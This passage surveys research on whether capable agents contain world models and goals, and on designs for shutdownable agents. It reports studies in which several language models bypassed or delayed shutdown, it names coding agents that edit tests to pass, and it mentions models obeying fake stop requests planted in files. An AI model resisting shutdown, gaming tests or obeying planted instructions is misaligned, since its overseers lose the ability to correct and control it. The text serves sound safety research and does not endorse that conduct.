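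An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.5 can infer that it believes treatment 1's advantage in state A equals treatment 2's advantage in state B. Here both are 0.6. If the agent wrongly believed that treatment 2 cured half the patients in state A, the advantages would be 0.4 and 0.6, and it would switch at 0.6 instead. But one switch doesn't reveal all four cure rates the agent believes. An agent that believed treatment 1 cured 0.7 of patients in state A and 0.4 in state B, and treatment 2 cured 0.5 and 0.6, would also switch at 0.5.

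An observer who already knows the cure rates can use a switch to work out an unknown probability. Suppose 80% of the patients on a ward are naturally in state A. The experimenter leaves each patient alone with probability q, and otherwise puts the patient in state B. The probability of state A is then 0.8q, so the agent switches when 0.8q = 0.5, which is at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch at that value can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to find that 80% of the ward's patients are naturally in state A.

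### Agents that adapt to many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) based a theorem on this method in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment as a graph of causes and effects, with probabilities for each variable's values given its direct causes. An experimenter can fix a variable, swap its values, hide an observation from the agent, or choose randomly among such changes. The agent knows which change the experimenter has made and must respond without retraining. Its regret is how much lower its policy's expected utility is than that of the best policy for the changed environment.

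They prove that if the agent has zero regret after every such change, its policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes an outcome's spread but not its average. If the agent's regret is at most a small δ, its policies determine an approximate model that may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these changes.

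The direction of causation matters because an agent can't work out from correlations alone how to respond to a change. Suppose infection and fever usually occur together. Patient records fit both the hypothesis that infection causes fever and the reverse, but the two hypotheses predict different things about patients whose fever a drug has lowered. An observer can find out which hypothesis an agent's policies imply by using switches to work out the probability of fever when the experimenter fixes infection, and of infection when she fixes fever. If only fixing infection changes the probability of the other, infection causes fever.

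The theorem requires the observer to know the agent's utility function, and the agent to do well after a very large set of changes, including changes to variables it cannot see. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes still reveals part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its utility. The treatment example satisfies this assumption only if we count the cure rates as part of the utility function. A coding agent violates it, because its edits change the files that determine whether the tests pass. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, that addresses decisions that do alter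 those parts of the environment.

### Agents that pursue long goals

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for several things, including learned simulators and models that generate video. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it for an estimate of the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. They show that an agent must have learned these probabilities if it can achieve many multi-step goals, even if its environment never changes.

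The proof is based on which of two goals an agent chooses to pursue. For example, suppose an unreliable test passes 60% of the time. An agent has to run it 100 times, and its first action commits it to getting either at most k passes or more than k. A capable agent will aim for more than k when k is 50 and for at most k when k is 70. If it switches when k is about 60, its policy contains the information that the test passes about 60% of the time.

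In general, let n be the largest number of steps in the goals, and suppose that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.055 for goals of 201 steps. Even if δ is 0.9, the error is at most about 0.15 for goals of 201 steps.

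The bound is weak for rare events. If a command deletes the user's data with probability 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.2 and n = 201 allows an error of up to 0.0035, so the agent could treat the deletion as impossible. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. For example, it has to know that asking the user is more likely to work than repairing the code, but not whether the chances are 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1.

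Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it decreased as agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, which a coding agent can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model.

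### Information in a policy and structure in a network

These results differ from Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs to an agent whether or not they match the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a world-model and a utility function even to a random policy. Their theorem recovers the real transition probabilities, because an agent without that information could not succeed at so many goals. They can also recover a mistaken world-model if they assume the agent does well by its own beliefs. For Levine's delivery drone, the method would then recover the map with the highway marked as the customer's address.

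But both theorems are about the agent's policy, not the program that implements it. An observer could extract a world-model from Russell and Norvig's table of a capable agent's responses, even if the agent only looked up entries in that table and never predicted anything. Real networks are far too small to store such a table, which is a reason to expect something more compact inside them. The theorems don't establish what that is, or whether the agent uses it to plan.

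The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, has a similar gap. People often summarise it as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt note that it shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that this response could be trivial. They credit this criticism to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who proposed a programme of "selection theorems". These would establish what structure a system must have if training, evolution or a market has selected it for success in a range of environments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the programme for agents that make decisions under uncertainty. The two results above belong to the same line of work, but a researcher who wants a mechanism model still needs to connect the information in the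 policy to parts of the network.

### Behaviour does not fix the goal

Both theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent wants. If she doesn't, a switch at p = 0.6 in the treatment example has two possible explanations. The agent may believe that treatment 2 cures half the patients in state A. Or it may have the right cure rates but dislike treatment 1's side effects, and subtract 0.12 of a cure for each use of it.

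Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is worse if the observer also doesn't know how rational the agent is. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Every reward function fits every possible behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. A coding agent that always edits the tests could be any of these:

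- a competent planner that wants the tests to pass;
- a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal and wants the tests to fail;
- a planner that edits the tests whatever its reward function is, and has no goal at all.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because the observer can assume any planner, however strange. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The third explanation is among the simplest because it adds almost nothing to a description of the agent's behavior. The second is about as simple as the first because it only reverses the goal and the planner. The explanation people would find reasonable is usually more complicated, since it has to separate what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes.

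Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that AI systems that try to learn what people want need assumptions about human rationality that they cannot get from any observation. Savage's method and the measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues make similar assumptions about how an agent's goals lead to its actions. With an AI system, researchers can also examine its internals, which could show whether it compares options or just follows a habit.

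### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in world-model or search procedure.

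The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict facts from the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, or next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predicted moves also formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, which suggests that the network was using the time to improve its plan.

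A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and altered the network's activity to represent the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along it 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size succeeded only 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

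*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design makes its plans. The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

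The network extends each plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The weights that extend the routes encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world-model. The researchers used this knowledge to multiply the relevant weights by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable and let the network solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is strong evidence of explicit search, because a collection of habits for familiar boards would be unlikely to respond this way. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

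### Search and habit in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network alone, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's activity at that later move's target square had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move, so the network was using the information.

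Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. Since Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that call for look-ahead, their results don't show how often the network relies on it in ordinary play.

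*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and tested whether its look-ahead had failed or something else had overruled it. The paper concludes that learned priors, which are tendencies to favour certain moves, can override look-ahead. This fits the model by Ortega and colleagues, in which deliberation only partly changes a default policy. So a developer who finds a planning process inside her coding agent can't assume that it controls every action. The agent might predict that editing a test will break the program and edit it anyway, because training had strengthened that habit.

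### Evidence of a stored goal

A network can plan toward a goal without having a separate part that represents the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network has a learned value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. They call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every step, but nothing in the stored routes represents this penalty, so the network's values don't quite match its training. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

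This shows that the network evaluates its plans. It is weaker evidence of a stored goal, because training gave the network only one aim and the preference for targets is built into the weights that construct the routes. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could change one part of a network and make the same planning process pursue something else. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini et al., 2023) came closer to this. It identified eleven channels that track the location of a piece of cheese, and changing them partly redirected the agent. But the channels may represent only where the cheese is, while other parts of the network make the agent go there.

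There is stronger evidence that language models have world-models than that they have goals. Li and colleagues (2022, described by Richens and Everitt) trained a small network of this type to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network learned to represent the board, and when the researchers edited that representation, its predictions changed to fit the new position. This shows that the network keeps track of the current state and uses it to make predictions. To plan, it would also have to predict how its own moves change the state.

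There is also some evidence of planning. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it writes the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended differently. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations from this work hold only for the prompts studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any level. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally. The patterns that control a persona's traits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to predict the outcomes it prefers, show that something like preferences can affect what a network does, but not that the network stores a utility function and searches for actions that maximise it.

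Coding agents also write out plans in words, which are much easier to read than a network's activity. A developer can test whether a written plan affects what the agent does by changing it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban plans. For example, she can replace "ask the user, then repair the code" with "edit the tests" and check whether the agent's next actions follow the new plan. If they don't, the plan had little influence on them. This test works only for reasoning the agent writes down, and Levine notes that new models are increasingly able to reason without doing so.

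## Does a general theory of agents help with making particular systems safe?

Researchers who look for plans and goals inside networks have to study one network at a time. A general theory of agents would save much of that work if developers could use it to learn something about every capable system, including systems that nobody has built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where Yudkowsky and Demski worked, spent years on such a theory, including the work on embedded agency and logical induction. Other safety researchers doubted that the theory would ever make a real AI system safer.

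### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018, Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the outlook he thought lay behind MIRI's work. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, the participants do not even agree on what their disagreement is.

Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, which has an exact formula and which physicists can prove things about. Ngo expected it to be more like evolutionary fitness, partly because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks looks so messy. Fitness matters as much in biology as momentum does in physics, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

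By 2020 Ngo preferred to ask how much we can learn about the AI systems we worry about from the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence. AIXI is an example of such a limit. He pointed out that biologists use the concept of fitness without supposing that a perfectly fit organism could exist, and he suspected that perfect rationality makes no more sense than perfect fitness.

Demski replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that the theory was worth having anyway. Evolution explains similarities across species, although nobody can calculate the fitness of a particular animal from its traits. Biologists have also built further theory on fitness, such as kin selection. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

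r × B > C

where r is how closely the two animals are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

Demski also denied that MIRI took perfect rationality for granted. He said its researchers had inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to break it down into parts that fit the physical world. He gave logical induction as an example, though he admitted it still needs a massive amount of computation.

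So far, the evidence favours the comparison with fitness. The formula for momentum applies to every moving object, whereas the utility model described the chat models in Blocksworld badly unless the modeller added a hidden penalty. But biologists can estimate fitness by counting offspring, then use the estimate in equations that predict how a population will change. An agent's goal is harder to estimate because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, nobody can infer it from behaviour without first assuming how the agent turns goals into actions.

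The history of biology doesn't clearly favour either side's method. Ngo thinks the main insights behind evolution came from observing particular organisms, which suggests that AI researchers should study particular systems first. He grants that Thomas Malthus, whose work influenced Darwin, argued from an extreme case by asking what happens if a population keeps growing.

### Building on an imprecise theory

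Shah agreed that researchers could learn more about ideal agents, but doubted that it would help anyone build safer AI in time. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because the theory of logic gates is so precise that programmers can forget about the gates. He thinks an imprecise theory supports only conclusions about things closely related to it. As the wiki page sets it out, his argument has three premises:

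- it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it;
- real AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of embedded agency;
- those theories will always be imprecise.

Demski agreed that the precision of the theory was the point in dispute. Precision matters because errors accumulate over the levels of an argument. If each level independently has a 0.9 probability of holding, the probability that all of them hold is 0.73 for three levels and 0.35 for ten. Another participant replied that engineers can allow for errors of a known size, as computer designers do for transistors that fail. For example, a majority vote among three independent components that are each right 90% of the time is right about 97% of the time. Majority voting works less well for AI, because three copies of a coding agent will often make the same mistake.

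Demski also replied that in computer security, confidence in a secure system comes from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and doesn't require an accurate model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build. One such assumption is that the agent cannot write to the server that holds the tests. If this is true, the tests are protected whatever the agent wants, and a developer can check it without any theory of agency.

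### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky defended MIRI's work with a fictional dialogue about people who want to reach the Moon but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. In the story, a mathematician studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her critic objects that real rockets are not cannonballs and face practical problems such as wind. She answers that people who cannot solve even this simplified problem should not expect to reach the Moon.

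The analogy is a good argument for studying simplified problems. An engineer who cannot say what a safe agent would do with unlimited computation probably does not understand the goal well enough. But Newton's laws apply to a rocket whoever builds it, while theorems about utility maximisers apply to a network only if training has given it suitable preferences. Rocket engineers also use the theory to choose a trajectory, whereas developers train a network and then have to find out what it learned. The wiki page raises the related doubt that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it.

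Shah preferred a comparison with medicine. He argued that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, even if the theory of fitness is fascinating. This is good advice when researchers can run many trials and survive the failures, but worse if they might not survive the first serious one. Shah granted that his side's strategy looks weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because there would be less evidence to learn from.

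### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Designs that came from the theory are better evidence than analogies. The most developed design addresses the shutdown problem, which is to build an agent that shuts down when told to, does not try to prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise does its job well.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) starts from theorems that suggest it is hard to design a useful agent that won't try to influence when it is shut down. Suppose a coding agent has no preference between stopping at noon with five bugs fixed and stopping in the evening with eight. If its preferences are complete, a ninth bug fixed by the evening makes it prefer the evening, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. A sixth bug fixed by noon gives it a reason to hasten shutdown. Such an agent will leave the timing of shutdown alone only if it values the two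 outcomes exactly equally.

The theorems assume completeness, so Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences, which prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent prefers fixing six bugs to fixing five if it runs until noon either way, but has no preference between any outcome in which it runs until noon and any in which it runs until evening, however good or bad either is. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In reply to the worry about money pumps, he says such an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

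In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will stop, because nearly every action leaves some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent will then compare two options X and Y by adding up their utilities for each possible length l, and will choose X over Y if

Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l)

The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear in the formula. The agent therefore acts as if it could not affect when it stops. The numbers in this example are invented:

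| Option | Utility if stopped at noon | Utility if stopped in the evening | Chance of running until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| First disable the stop command | 2 | 9 | 0.9 |

An expected utility maximiser disables the command, because doing so has an expected utility of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, compared with 3.7 for working. Thornley's agent compares 13 for working with 11 for disabling the command, so it keeps working. It does so even if the utilities measure something its developer would hate, which is the design's main attraction. Thornley offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent either good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

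The protection depends on resistance lowering the agent's total utility. If disabling the stop command also freed enough memory to raise its two utilities to 4 and 11, the agent would disable it, since the total of 15 is more than 13.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

*The Shutdown Problem* proposed a way to train such agents, which is to give them less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports an early test on simple agents in gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the test to neural networks and many more gridworlds. Their agents collect coins before a time limit, and can press a button that delays shutdown. An agent goes through the same gridworld repeatedly and cannot remember its earlier choices.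 On run i, a coin of value c brings the reward

r = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where a is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. With two possible lengths, an agent that collects everything available on its second run gets about 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. Since it cannot remember the first choice, its best policy is to choose between the lengths with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

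The researchers scored each agent's neutrality by how random its choice of length was, and its usefulness by the share of available coins it collected in the time it had chosen. With two lengths, both scores run from 0 to 1. In gridworlds not seen in training, two versions scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.74 for neutrality, so these agents' choices were still noticeably uneven. The two versions were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar gridworlds scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

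The online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a harder test, the models faced an unfamiliar situation in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training roughly halved the average probability that they did so. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

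The training carried over to a new kind of choice, which is encouraging. But an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would never give anything up to interfere with shutdown, so the theorem does not yet describe these models. A 30% chance of interfering would also be far too high for a shutdown mechanism that people rely on. These experiments don't show whether a much more capable agent would fit the theorem better or worse.

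### Is the design worth its cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the design makes agents less useful. In one of the gridworlds used by Cullen and colleagues, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary maximiser gets 4, while a neutral agent gets 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 400, the maximiser would get 400 and the neutral agent would average 201. Both agents would score 1 for usefulness, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

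Thornley's agent need not choose at random when every option leaves both lengths possible, so the loss in ordinary use may be smaller, but some loss remains. Suppose a coding agent's session will expire in ten minutes, and renewing it takes a few seconds. If renewal affects only how long the agent runs, the agent will not spend those seconds renewing it, even if the user would obviously want it to. The developer would have to make sessions renew automatically.

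Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show shutdown to be such a hard problem. They assume the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. But an agent may learn from a request to stop that continuing is dangerous, as in an assistance game, or it may care about obeying the request. He compares this with his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict disaster, but a weaker one to Thornley's design, which is meant for agents that have failed to learn to respect such requests.

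### Two other designs from theory

Benavoli and colleagues reach a different solution by rejecting the continuity axiom. Their agent compares options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only when options tie on obedience. No amount of useful work can then outweigh disobedience. They admit that it is hard to learn from preference data that a person wants the agent to shut down only when she asks. Like the agent that puts a user's data above everything else, this one may get little done if every command carries some risk of missing a stop instruction.

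Another proposal relies on how an agent learns. When Q-learning updates its estimate for an action, it uses the value of the best next action, even if an operator forces the agent to stop instead. Being interrupted in a situation therefore does not teach the agent that the situation is bad, provided it still gets enough chances to try everything. Here theory identified a safe algorithm, but the guarantee does not carry over to language models trained in other ways.

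Cullen and colleagues list many more proposals, including agents whose only goal is to shut themselves down and agents that care about results only up to a deadline. They say many of the proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents. They count only three with experimental support, which is few after more than a decade of work on the problem.

### What developers can learn without the theory

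Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

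None of these fixes used a model of agency. But they work only on a system that intends to follow instructions, and small details can matter a lot. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested current models more thoroughly. They inserted stop requests into records of agents doing software repairs and command-line tasks, and of real developers' conversations, then checked how seven models responded. The models could check whether a request came from their operator by verifying a digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the software repairs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the conversations.

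Before adding the signature check, the researchers had run a smaller test with plain requests. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 47.5% of these requests, compared with 11.7% in the main test, and Fable 5 disobeyed 23%, compared with none. Some models obeyed too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases where the researchers had hidden a fake request in a file or a query result. The main test also gave the models clearer instructions and reminders, so the signature check may not account for all of the improvement. Still, it makes little sense to ask whether a model will stop without asking whose orders it is following, and the shutdown theorems omit that second question.

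The failures do not fit one simple utility function either. Kimi K3 verified one request to stop but still delayed because its finished repair was "complete and unsubmitted", much as Omohundro would have predicted. But Qwen's disobedience on the command-line tasks fell from 21.6% early in the record to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it found the requests suspicious less often. An agent whose only goal was to finish would have no reason to become more obedient as the end approached.

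Theory helped motivate these experiments. Biyani and colleagues cite Omohundro's argument and later theorems as reasons to expect resistance, and Thornley is one of the authors. Theory contributed less to the remedies, which were clearer instructions and a standard method of authentication.

Developers' safety work also seems to rely on narrower models of agency. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic treat an assistant as a character that training selects. Levine observes that current safety practice depends on reading AI models' written reasoning, which assumes that it reflects how they decide. Developers can test either assumption on their systems without first deciding whether every capable agent maximises utility.

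### Levine's case for more mathematics

Levine thinks the shortcomings of current practice are a reason to do more theory. He wants AI systems to be legible (people can understand how they represent concepts), steerable (simple interventions change their behaviour predictably), and cooperative with people and one another. The usual way to steer a network, altering its internal activity as it runs, is often unreliable. He argues that developers need precise definitions of goals and beliefs to measure them in an agent, and that a theory predicting an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance. He leaves the question of what AI ought to do to philosophy, economics and politics.

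One of Levine's open problems builds on Richens and Everitt's method of inferring an agent's beliefs from where its decisions change. Their proof assumes the observer knows the exact probability of every action. A real experimenter sees one action at a time, so Levine asks how many experiments it would take to recover the agent's causal model to a given accuracy.

The earlier example of two treatments shows the difficulty. A perfect agent switches treatments when the probability of state A is 0.5. If the agent always chose the better treatment, an experimenter could locate that point to within 0.01 with six questions, each halving the range. If it chose the better treatment only 60% of the time, she would need to repeat a question about 65 times to be 95% sure which treatment it favoured, and at 51% she would need to repeat it about 6,800 times.

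Some uncertainty would remain even then. If the agent's cure rate may fall up to 0.03 short of the best possible, it can choose either treatment whenever the probability of state A is between 0.475 and 0.525. No number of questions will then reveal exactly where it should switch. Levine asks how the number of experiments depends on this shortfall, and suggests starting with diagrams that contain only two variables.

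With a solution, a developer could work out how many trials she needs to trust an audit of an agent's beliefs. But a coding agent would still violate the original theorem's assumptions whenever it edited a file. Shah worries about this kind of gap between a two-variable diagram and a deployed coding agent.

### What would count as success or failure

A fair test would compare a design from theory with the best ordinary methods. Researchers could train one copy of a capable coding agent with the reward used by Cullen and colleagues, and another on many examples of agents obeying genuine requests to stop. Both copies would get clear instructions and a signature check. The researchers would then measure how often each copy resists shutdown in situations unlike its training, and how much useful work it does.

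Thornley's design is supposed to work even when an agent has bad goals, so the researchers should also repeat the comparison with agents trained to pursue a bad goal, such as passing tests by any means. If his design kept these agents from resisting shutdown where training on examples failed, and did so without unacceptable drawbacks, the general theory would have made a particular system safer. If both methods worked equally well, the theory would have produced a usable training method, but not a better one. If the agent chose randomly in gridworlds but still gave something up to stay on during real work, Shah's doubts about building on such theories would look justified.

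One failed design would not refute the whole approach, since a better design might follow from another theorem. Its defenders should therefore say in advance which results would change their minds. The approach is most valuable for systems too dangerous to test freely. Researchers can check it for those systems only indirectly, by using the theory to predict how the next generation of models will behave before anyone trains them. If those predictions are repeatedly no better than extrapolations from the previous generation's test results, developers will have little reason to rely on the theory for more dangerous systems.
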